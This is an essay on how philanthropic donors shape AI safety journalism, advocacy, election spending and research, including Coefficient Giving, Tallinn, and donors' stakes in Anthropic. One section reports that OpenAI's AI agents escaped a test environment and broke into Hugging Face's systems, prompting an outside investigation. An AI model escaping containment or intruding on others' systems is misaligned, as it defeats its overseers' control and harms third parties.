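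These rules protect individual stories better than they protect the choice of subject. According to Abu-Fadel, the fund's priorities include how AI companies and their political allies influence US politics and regulation. The influence of Coefficient and Tallinn is also an important subject, but it is not among the priorities she lists. A newsroom could use its grant to investigate both, but it may be less inclined to propose a story about Coefficient and Tallinn to a funder that gets 97% of its money from them.

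AI companies also fund journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) puts OpenAI's cash support for US newsrooms over the last few years at $25 million, two and a half times Tarbell's pledge. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, opposes vetting donors by their politics or business practices. He argues that a newsroom that refuses some donors seems to endorse the others and invites doubts about whether it can cover the rejected ones fairly.

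There is some evidence that the fellowships have improved reporting. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote that Tarbell's journalists often asked him better questions and made fewer errors than more senior reporters. But he was recommending a $10,000 donation to the center and judging coverage of his own field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who also thinks well of the center, wasn't sure people needed fellowships to do this work, since technology reporting was already growing quickly.

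The same doubt applies to *Machine Gods*. Roose and Newton were well known from their earlier podcast, *Hard Fork*, and might have found another sponsor. A year-long investigation by a local newsroom would probably depend more on a grant.

### An outside investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave outside researchers access to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked with two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Greenblatt was under contract to METR, and the investigators took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

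TNW reported that Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is convincing here because an investigator who takes no money from the company needs other income, and governments have had trouble keeping their own specialists.

One success, however, is weak evidence about the average grant. Berger said in the Asterisk debate that Coefficient models much of its giving on venture capital, where perhaps 1% of bets produce the whole portfolio's value. If AI grants follow that pattern, the best-known examples will always look impressive, even if most others achieve very little.

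### Money in the 2026 elections

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races by mid-October 2026, nearly three weeks before election day. The total includes donations from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood, and money from the Guardrails Alliance, which is backed by technology workers.

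Their main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC that technology executives and investors launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It had supported more than 40 candidates from both parties by the autumn, but had spent less than its opponents expected. It still held over $31 million at the end of June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

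These figures do not show which side spent more, because the $48 million is spending up to October, while the $31 million is what Leading the Future had left in June and could have spent over the summer. Still, the safety donors came much closer to matching the industry than they could have expected when it announced its first $100 million.

Some of them gave because of that announcement. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he did not want a repeat of 2024, when cryptocurrency companies' money had an outsized influence on candidates' positions. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if they expected a rich opponent to attack them. A large super PAC can have this effect without spending much, as long as candidates believe it might spend heavily. Rival donors can weaken the threat by promising to help the candidates it attacks.

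This is quite different from the philanthropy that Reich defends. He calls partisan spending political giving, which is lawful but has a different purpose. A foundation that tests an idea and takes it to a legislature leaves the legislators free to refuse, whereas a donor who helps elect those legislators is trying to settle the answer in advance, as is the company on the other side. Election spending also gets no charitable deduction, so Reich's complaint about public subsidy does not apply to it.

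It is hard to tell what such spending achieves, even when a favoured candidate wins. Party, incumbency and the national mood usually matter more than any single issue, and both sides can raise their win rates by backing likely winners. The director of the Guardrails Alliance told Curi that the test was whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation lost, and whether people understood the money as a central reason for the loss. Because the second part of that test depends on public perception, the argument over why a candidate lost could affect later votes on AI more than the spending itself did.

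### The charge of manufactured opposition

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, popularised the term "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the charge that a few wealthy donors pay for a large network of organisations that mainly produce fear of AI. The term adapts President Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex. Coefficient's dominance of AI safety funding gives the charge some support.

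Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress, made a similar complaint about accountability groups. He told Pluribus News that Omidyar Network's strategy was to create and fund several non-profits that could form "kind of an echo chamber". If five groups depend on the same donor, a legislator who hears from all of them may assume that five separate constituencies are concerned, and so have less independent evidence than they think.

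But Kovacevich also described the industry's opponents as a three-legged stool: organised labour, industries that technology has disrupted, and public interest groups that foundations fund. The first two have their own money and their own reasons to object. An actors' union that fears digital copies of its members, for example, doesn't need Omidyar Network to prompt it to object. His criticism therefore applies only to the public interest groups, and it is fair where they hide their common funder.

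In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. It wanted to know who funded them and whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home during dinner, and that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about SB 53.

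OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that it was reasonable to ask about Encode's funding because Encode had intervened on Musk's side in the lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them. Kwon's argument could justify asking Encode about Musk, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for messages about a state law that had little to do with the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

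The groups could weaken such suspicions by naming their donors, as Tarbell does for gifts above $10,000. Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous, but a group that asks companies to be transparent about AI while hiding its own donors is easy to criticize.

### What people thought without being paid

Paying people to organise is different from paying them to hold an opinion. In 2017, a contractor for the power company Entergy hired actors to attend a public hearing in New Orleans and support a new power plant. Their support was manufactured because they had no view of their own to express. By contrast, a donor who pays a lawyer to write a bill the lawyer already favours is paying for the lawyer's time.

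Most of the citizen groups in Jack Walker's survey needed outside money to start. If needing outside money made a cause artificial, most of those groups' causes would have been artificial. A better test is whether many people hold the opinion without being paid and would still hold it if the donor stopped giving.

Opinion polls suggest that many Americans are worried about AI and want safety rules for it. The Pew Research Center, whose main funder draws on an old oil fortune, has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. In 2025, 10% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

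The timing is rough evidence against the idea that advocacy manufactured this concern. Over a third of Americans were already more concerned than excited in 2021, before most of the current advocacy groups had much money. Concern rose sharply between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute published its widely reported call for a pause in AI development then too, so a donor-funded campaign may have contributed to the increase. But concern stayed almost flat through 2025 while Coefficient's AI grants grew quickly, and it should have kept rising if donors were manufacturing public opinion.

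Local campaigns against data centres are further evidence. Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise, water use and the loss of land. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 142 local groups in 24 states and $64 billion of blocked or delayed projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Curi reported that by 2026 this opposition was mobilising communities in both Republican and Democratic districts. Some donors, including the European AI & Society Fund, support such campaigns, but people who live near the sites have plenty of reason to object even without funding.

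People inside the industry have also spent their own money. OpenAI researchers donated to pro-regulation candidates, and staff objected to Brockman's gift. They had more to lose than to gain from opposing their employer's president. Their concern about the risks may be mistaken, but no one had to pay them for it.

None of this shows that the public shares the donors' priorities. Someone who tells Pew they are concerned about AI may be thinking of a lost job, a child's chatbot or a fake video, and may never have considered an AI system that escapes human control. A large majority for "rules" is not the same as support for data centre certification or a ban on superintelligence. The donors did not invent the public's concern, but they have a lot of influence over which version of it is presented to legislators with a draft bill.

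Diane Ravitch, a historian of education, made a related objection when the Gates, Broad and Walton foundations campaigned together for changes to American schools. In Boston Review, Reich asked whether she would have complained if they had promoted reforms she liked. The same question applies to both sides of the AI debate. Sacks's allies rarely describe Leading the Future as an industrial complex, and safety advocates who condemn its spending are often less troubled by their own side's $48 million. An objection to rich donors' influence is more convincing when the critic also applies it to donors they agree with.

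## What does this funding leave out?

Donors can narrow a field of advocacy without giving anyone orders. The simplest way is to decline to fund a subject, or to stop funding it. They can also favour certain kinds of organisation. If grants pay for policy experts but never for membership drives, people who want to work on AI full-time will tend to set up research institutes. Groups that depend on one donor may also drop ideas they expect the donor to dislike, even if the donor would have accepted them.

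Grant records list the groups that received money, but rarely those that applied and were turned down, and they can't list groups that never formed. When an approach is missing from the records, donors may have refused to fund it, or nobody may have asked them to.

### Good Ventures' exits in 2024

The best-documented case is that of the largest donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In June 2024 it announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, or less than $29 million a year at its 2023 rate. It closed no whole programme, and no focus area lost as much as 10% of its grants, but it stopped expanding into new causes by default.

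The announcement did not list the sub-causes. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave research on digital minds as one example of work that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. This research asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. People who knew the affected groups also named work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp.

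Good Ventures explained that each new subject took up a lot of its leaders' time and energy, which it had not planned for. It wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt more convinced by. It said the decision was its own, not the Open Philanthropy staff's, and was not a judgement on the grantees' work. It also said it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded.

Critics suspected that "time and energy" was a polite way of saying "reputation". Moskovitz answered them in a long public discussion online, which few donors who give as much as he does would do. He said "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because each controversial grant also used up attention, political influence and his tolerance for stress, and he had less of these to spare than money.

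Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where he and Tuna had made a grant in 2019 to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city came to see him as a Boudin backer. A public statement did little to change their minds.

Moskovitz once proposed giving money to an independent body that could make unpopular grants on its own authority. His team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever it funded, and he came to agree.

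He also said he could perhaps be persuaded to fund insect welfare ahead of chicken or pig welfare, but that nobody had persuaded him yet. He thought the subject of digital minds was morally important, but feared it would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He hoped another donor would both fund it and explain it.

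Moskovitz said he didn't spell out the individual decisions because more detail would give people more to attack. He was thinking mainly of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who include many of his grantees. His caution is understandable, but it probably made the exits more damaging. A group that doesn't know exactly what a donor will refuse has to guess, and a cautious group will avoid anything doubtful. Other donors also could not easily fill gaps that nobody had listed.

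### The chilling effect

The sharpest critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. He had a personal stake, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding every Lightcone programme except LessWrong, but much of his argument was about other people's work. He said that strange questions had first drawn talented researchers to AI safety, along with other donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. He argued that careful thinking sometimes leads people to conclusions that hurt their social standing, and that those who fear for their funding will stop short of them. He also thought that a movement trying to control artificial minds had gone wrong if it would not ask whether those minds had moral value.

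Habryka said he could tell from his exchanges with Open Philanthropy's staff that they had become more guarded. Moskovitz replied that he trusted Habryka's reading of their feelings more than his own, and that on this reading his decisions had clearly had a chilling effect. He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. He added that many of the staff disagreed with him and that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job over it.

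The admission deserves some weight because a donor has little reason to make it unless he believes it. But Moskovitz was relying on what Habryka had told him, so it is not independent confirmation. Nobody has published a survey of staff or grantees that would show how many changed their plans.

In a later podcast, Habryka said he thought the effect arose because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A project therefore had to look obviously harmless to the donor's reputation, he said, and one that was safe but took some explaining would fail that test. In an earlier exchange, he had also guessed that criticising Moskovitz in public could hurt an applicant's chances. The podcast's makers acknowledged that it was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send a speaker but sent a written reply.

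### Right-of-centre AI policy

Habryka also claimed that Good Ventures avoided American policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, confirmed only that Good Ventures had indicated some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move, and Good Ventures did pay for work that engaged with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships in Congress.

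Muehlhauser's main reply was that conservative groups lacked good projects, not money. His team regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them. After years of searching, the team had found only a few that met its standard. He considered this work especially urgent because most people in AI policy leaned left and knew mainly others on the left.

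Habryka did not believe him. He thought Muehlhauser's team never met most of the people who could do this work, partly because of choices the team and Good Ventures had already made.

The grant records do not settle the matter. Habryka had an AI model review Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and concluded that there was no public counterexample to his claim, though he admitted that the test was rough and covered a short period. Another participant in the debate pointed to three immigration policy grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and to support in 2021 for a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had worked with the right before, but none was for AI, and the 2021 one came well before the change Habryka was describing.

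Habryka and Muehlhauser could both be right. People decide whether to start an organisation partly based on who would fund it. If conservatives expect the largest donor to turn them down, fewer will start AI policy groups, and grantmakers can then truthfully say that good proposals are scarce. Money from other donors helps only if potential founders know about it. A shortage of applicants is therefore weak evidence that a donor's preferences did no harm.

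In October 2025, sixteen months after the exits, Good Ventures partly reversed course. It was again willing to fund research on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. Open Philanthropy played down the change because it now had more donors it could take such projects to.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, had probably already lost significant funding for work on AI sentience because of the exits, according to a late 2024 estimate that its author called speculative. It had found some replacement money but no long-term commitments. A promise to consider right-of-centre proposals case by case still gives a founder less to plan around than an open call with published criteria.

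### Which approaches get little money?

The records can also be used to look for gaps that no donor has announced. Critics of AI philanthropy often name six approaches that seem to get little support. These are the clearest examples of grants or campaigns that do support them:

| Approach | Clearest examples of support |
|---|---|
| Mass membership | $516,000 through SFF for Encode, which young people founded; $2.4 million for 18 youth-led groups from a fund that Omidyar Network supports |
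| Labour organising | Omidyar Network's grant to the AFL-CIO Technology Institute; labour is one of Humanity AI's five areas |
| Protest | Support for local campaigns against data centres from the European AI & Society Fund |
| Pauses or bans | $1.61 million through SFF for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; FLI's own campaign to prohibit superintelligence |
| Redistribution and public ownership | Omidyar Network's grant to Economic Security Project Action, partly for proposals on publicly provided AI |
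| Groups outside rich countries | No clear example among the larger policy grants |

All six have some support, except perhaps the last, but the sums are small next to the $409 million that Coefficient directed to AI safety and related risks in 2025. Most of the examples also come from other donors.

Coefficient prefers professional organisations. In the sample of its grants from early 2025, five recipients got about 94% of the money for policy and advocacy: Oxford University, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Global Shield, SeedAI and Good Ancestors Policy. All five rely on paid specialists, and none is a union or a mass membership group.

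Muehlhauser has explained this preference by arguing that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from a few dozen people who worked for years behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on AI chips, government AI safety institutes and the draft code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. He thought public argument was perhaps necessary but only a small part of the work. Even so, he wanted people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly and often, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

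Habryka drew the opposite lesson about grants, tentatively guessing that the behind-the-scenes work had done more harm than good. He argued that specialists who could not speak openly about extinction had tied their cause to more partisan, short-term issues, and that the cause suffered when power changed hands in Washington. If political will is as scarce as both men think, membership groups and protests, which exist to create it, deserve more attention from donors than they get. Muehlhauser could answer that the evidence for the risks is still too unclear for public argument to achieve much, whoever funds it.

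Pauses and bans are the best example of an approach that one donor neglects and others support. Coefficient puts most of its AI money into research and training. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits and off-switches, and FLI can pay for its campaign from its own endowment. A group that wants a ban can therefore find money, but from few donors. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was about 5% of SFF's recommended total and equal to about 0.4% of Coefficient's $409 million.

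Small grants for labour organising do not necessarily mean that donors have neglected it. Unions collect dues, and several have campaigned on AI without much help from philanthropy. They may not have applied to the AI safety donors, who say little about wages or working conditions. Humanity AI does care about these subjects, but its open call barred unions from applying alone because of their tax status rather than their work.

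SFF's 2025 fairness track, which directed less money than planned, is harder to interpret. Its recommenders may have seen few applications they liked, or Tallinn may have given their views little weight. The track was also about using AI to help disempowered people, not specifically about taxing AI companies or public ownership of AI, so advocates of those policies may not have thought to apply.

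Protest is the least clear case. Most protests cost little and rely on volunteers, so organisers may not need large grants. But Moskovitz's reasons for ending his funding of other subjects suggest he would be uncomfortable funding protests. He expects the public to blame him for his grantees' later choices, and he probably would not want to be blamed for a crowd's actions too.

The gap outside rich countries comes partly from eligibility rules. Humanity AI's open call was limited to communities in the United States, and the European AI & Society Fund works in Europe. Coefficient has no such rule, and about half of its expected giving in 2026 is for global health charities. But it mostly supports people in poor countries through health care and seldom helps them influence how governments regulate AI. A donor could defend this as efficient because the leading American AI companies are subject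 first to American law, so a dollar spent in Washington may change more than a dollar spent in Nairobi. Still, people in most of the world have few paid advocates in decisions that could affect them as much as anyone.

Tax law might add to the preference for some approaches. David Pozen, a legal scholar, has argued that changes since 1969 push American foundations towards lawsuits and away from other ways of seeking change. The legal historian John Fabian Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, doubts this. He compares a movement's tactics to the flour and butter in a pie crust. If flour becomes cheaper, a sensible baker makes more pie rather than using a higher proportion of flour. Likewise, a movement that needs both lawsuits and lobbying will spend its savings on both.

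This works only if the movement can shift money between activities. An AI group with many donors can pay its researchers from a research grant and spend its other income on lobbying. A group that gets nearly everything from one foundation has hardly any other income to shift, so the limits on that foundation's money also limit what the group can do. As an exception, Witt also allows that tax rules can strengthen one side when activists already disagree about the best mix of tactics.

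### Channelling a movement that already exists

Sociologists have asked similar questions about the American civil rights movement. *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, combined newspaper reports of protests with data on grants to civil rights organisations to find out whether outside money had started the movement, and whether it had co-opted or redirected it. A set of university lecture slides, *Organizational Issues* (2014), summarises the results.

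The funding came after the protests began. Donors favoured the more moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and so "channelled" the movement's organised groups in a moderate direction. Funding fell after 1973, once disruption had died down. But some donors knowingly gave to militant groups, apparently because they wanted to support them, and the money did not seem to distract the wider movement from its more militant "Black power" agenda.

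Open Philanthropy was paying for AI safety research and fellowships before there was much public concern, so it helped to create a professional field and had no mass movement to channel. The findings fit opposition to data centres better, because residents began organising for their own reasons. If national donors now offer these local groups money, the civil rights record suggests the donors will prefer the more moderate ones.

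Professional groups also have advantages. Suzanne Staggenborg's research on abortion-rights organisations, which *Organizational Issues* also covers, found that formal organisations with paid staff survived hard times better and made coalitions easier. They also moved towards more conventional tactics. An AI group that must follow a bill through several legislative sessions needs the stability to survive hard times.

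Radical groups can help moderate ones raise money. Herbert Haines (1984) found that funding for moderate Black organisations grew between 1950 and 1970, and concluded that the radicals' militancy had increased it. FLI's demand for a ban on superintelligence could have a similar effect if it makes a transparency law look modest to donors as well as legislators. Nobody has yet tested this for AI.

Foundations can also draw a movement away from politics altogether. In a 2019 Niskanen Center podcast episode, *How Philanthropy Diverts Social Movements*, Erica Kohl-Arenas discusses her finding that foundations repeatedly encouraged California's farmworker movement to provide services instead of pursuing radical politics. Among recent AI grants, the OpenAI Foundation's $50 million for community groups comes closest to this pattern, since it helps non-profits explore how AI could improve their work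 without requiring them to seek new rules for AI.

### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis makes the stronger claim that an earlier donor used its money to influence the decisions of the NAACP, the leading American civil rights organisation of its time. She calls it "movement capture" when private funders do this to a civil rights organisation that needs their money. The donor was the American Fund for Public Service, the NAACP's biggest funder. People usually called it the Garland Fund, after Charles Garland, who had at first refused a million-dollar inheritance and then gave it to radical causes.

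Francis read the archives of both organisations. She also counted mentions of racial violence, labour, education and voting in the minutes of more than 300 monthly NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Lynching and mob violence received the most attention in every year until 1931. Attention to education then rose sharply.

Her explanation begins with a change in how the fund made grants. Garland had told the fund's directors not to use the money to control anyone's policies. In 1922 and 1923 the fund gave the NAACP about $3,400 to campaign for a federal anti-lynching bill. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the only Black member of the fund's board, recommended five priorities for its work on race, with the campaign against lynching first and fairer funding for Black schools last.

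In May 1929, with its assets dwindling, the fund stopped accepting applications and decided to consider only projects that its own directors or committees sponsored. One committee designed a legal campaign of about $300,000 for the NAACP to run, with just $10,000 for fighting lynching. A smaller plan in 1930 set aside $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, and no longer included work against racial violence.

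Letters show that the NAACP was uneasy. Walter White, who negotiated for it, was slow to send estimates and complained that Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, had not made clear what he wanted. When White finally sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship". The fund's board approved the plan six to five.

The Depression then wiped out much of the fund's wealth, and the fund cut its commitment to $10,000, with a chance of more later. In 1934 the NAACP's new lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided that this was too little for two campaigns and concentrated on education. Twenty years later that work led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Francis does not dismiss that achievement, but she criticizes historians for treating education as the NAACP's free choice and forgetting the campaign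 it displaced.

The letters are good evidence that Ernst shaped the plan. The count of board minutes is weaker evidence, because a board that has just won a large grant for education will discuss education more, even if it would have preferred to work on something else. The Depression and Houston's own judgement also contributed a lot to the last step, from several issues to one. Francis accepts that the need for money is part of the explanation and that the NAACP kept pressing Congress for an anti-lynching law.

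Witt, who wrote a history of the fund, once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the fund. He now finds the question of who co-opted whom less interesting, and describes a "mutual remaking". Black organisations learned organising methods from the unions that the fund supported, and the unions learned how much racism among white workers hindered them. The fund's board was also divided over the 1930 grant, which Communist Party members and their allies opposed because they wanted the money for groups closer to the party.

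Francis expects capture when an organisation is young or short of money and has few other donors, which describes many AI advocacy groups. The fund's 1929 decision also resembles Coefficient's current practice, in which staff find most grantees themselves. But the NAACP had been fighting lynching for years before the fund changed its approach. Many AI safety groups started with a donor's money and aims the donor already shared, so they had no earlier agenda to displace.

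Capture is more likely among organisations that had other priorities before AI money became available, such as a civil rights group that has long worked on housing and now finds it easier to raise money for work on algorithms. The best evidence would be letters like White's, or early drafts of grant proposals to compare with the versions donors approved. AI groups have published very few of either.

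## Do donors' stakes in AI companies soften criticism of those companies?

Several of the largest AI safety donors have owned shares in AI companies, especially Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. People whose organisations depend on these donors still criticised Anthropic very strongly in autumn 2026. It is hard to know whether the criticism would have come sooner, or from more groups, if the donors had never invested.

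### Who has a stake in Anthropic?

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. That May, the company announced its first large funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn. According to *Neuron Makers*, a self-published history of AI, the investors also included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, whose foundation now funds AI safety research. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, later invested $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying its customers, Fortune (2025) reported.

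Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and said that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had followed similar policies. He gave three reasons for it:

- Well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so refusing to invest would not stop them.
- He gives more when his own wealth grows.
- The world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to be worth most.

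Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn accepted this as a fair criticism of his own choice to invest. He said he had hesitated over the question of approval and discussed it at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But it was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had refused.

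If Anthropic did not need Tallinn's money, his investment probably did little to speed up AI. But it still gave him a lasting interest in the company's success, so Dai's worry about bias applies either way.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit, which they did not name, in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They can no longer spend the gains on themselves, but if the non-profit funds grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, a higher Anthropic share price still means more money for the causes they support.

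Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic writing on social media, alleges that the shares went to Good Ventures itself, and that their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. This is unconfirmed, but Good Ventures' tax returns should eventually show whether it is true, because private foundations must report their investments. If the figure is right, a law that made Anthropic 1% more valuable would add $77 million to the foundation's assets, almost a fifth of what Coefficient directed to AI safety and related risks in 2025.

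Bass also concludes that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is in effect on Anthropic's payroll. That does not follow, since Anthropic cannot stop a foundation from making grants just because the foundation owns Anthropic shares.

Coefficient itself also invests in companies, because businesses do some of the work on AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026 it said it would give any future shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says this is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient funds.

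The malaria charity is a sensible recipient because it has no role in AI policy. But the commitment applies to shares from Coefficient's own investments, so it does not appear to cover the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna acquired in 2021.

Accountability donors have smaller stakes. The Ford Foundation bought $5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024, about 0.03% of its assets, and Omidyar Network bought $1.5 million. The OpenAI Foundation has by far the most direct interest of any donor in the field, because its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares.

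### Family, staff and future gifts

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) with Moskovitz and Tuna, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and by February 2025 he was working for Anthropic. A critic who debated the investment with Tallinn wrote that Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to put money into the company.

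Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, and says these ties give staff useful knowledge but can also create conflicts. The public summary does not name the staff or the organisations, so outsiders cannot check how many of the ties involve Anthropic.

Future gifts may matter more than any shares Coefficient or its founders hold now. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's initial public offering in November 2026. The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two organisations likely to handle most of the new AI wealth.

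Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He said he had basically no idea how much it might receive, because the potential donors were a collection of individuals. That may be true, but an organisation that hopes to advise those individuals has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even after giving its shares to a malaria charity.

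### Three explanations that critics often combine

Critics of these ties often make three different claims as if they were one. The table sets out what each would lead us to expect:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors profit from rules that favour their company | They fund campaigns for rules that help Anthropic but do little for safety | They pay for stricter rules that Anthropic opposes |
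| Grantees avoid criticising a company in which their donor has a stake | A group criticises Anthropic less after it gets a grant, or is easier on Anthropic than on OpenAI for similar conduct | Groups that depend on these donors criticise Anthropic as often as independent groups do |
| Shared beliefs explain both the investment and the grants | Donors and grantees held their views before Anthropic existed, and still apply them when Anthropic acts against them | Their views moved in Anthropic's favour after the investment |

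All three explanations could be partly true. For years, most of the evidence fitted more than one of them because Anthropic and the safety groups usually wanted similar laws. Both supported SB 53, California's 2025 safety law, and either self-interest or shared beliefs would have led to that support. The same was true of the licensing proposals that critics described to Politico in 2023 as a gift to the leading AI companies.

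The timing supports the explanation that donors and Anthropic's founders already shared beliefs about AI. Open Philanthropy took an interest in AI safety about ten years ago, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board four years before Anthropic began. Tallinn thought Anthropic's founders did not want investors' desire for profit to heavily influence their early strategy, which would explain why they took money from people who already shared their fears. The investment therefore cannot have created the donors' concern about AI, though it could still have changed how they judged Anthropic.

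The most useful evidence comes from cases where Anthropic wanted a weaker rule than safety advocates did. If donors were mainly protecting their investment in Anthropic, the groups they fund would probably have supported the company or stayed quiet.

### What happens after a company gives to a non-profit?

The best general evidence comes from companies' charitable gifts. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini, Raymond Fisman and colleagues studied US federal regulation from 2003 to 2016. Agencies must normally publish proposed rules and invite comments. The researchers matched comments from companies and non-profits with records of grants from the companies' foundations, and used software to measure how similar the comments were.

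They found three patterns:

- Shortly after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company.
- Its comments were closer in content to the company's than other non-profits' comments on the same rule were.
- When a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

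The first result is about timing, so a lasting similarity of views cannot fully explain it. But the grants may not have changed anyone's mind. A company could fund a group that already agrees with it just when a rule is coming up, and the group could then afford to comment. The effect on the regulator is much the same, because a comment that looks independent comes from a group the company has recently paid.

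Most non-profits never comment on most federal rules, so even a large percentage increase in commenting can mean only a few extra comments. The study is strong evidence that corporate gifts and non-profits' positions are connected on average, but it offers little evidence about whether any particular non-profit has changed its position.

A founder such as Moskovitz also differs from a company's foundation in ways that should weaken the effect. The companies in the study commented on rules that affected their own business, and they could use their giving to support their lobbying. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, does not run Anthropic, and began funding AI safety before he invested in the company. Many of his grantees chose their field because they already agreed with him, so their comments would resemble his views even if he owned no shares.

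A founder may have more influence than a corporate donor in one respect, because a non-profit that loses a modest corporate grant can often replace it, but few other donors could replace Coefficient's funding.

The AI gifts most like those studied in *Hall of Mirrors* come from the companies themselves or from foundations that depend on them. The OpenAI Foundation is already making such grants, and Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Researchers could repeat the study by comparing these grantees' comments on AI rules with the companies' comments, before and after the grants.

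### Muehlhauser's list of critics

Around the end of 2024, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy answered the charge of silence by writing that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and that their safety precautions were inadequate. He also said that several grantees regularly criticised the companies in official communications, and that groups his organisation had supported often proposed policies that nearly all of them seemed to oppose.

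Some readers doubted this, so he posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected. A reader asked whether Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox's Future Perfect section, was really a grantee. The colleague checked again and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, so neither Piper nor Sigal Samuel, who also wrote for it, belonged on the list.

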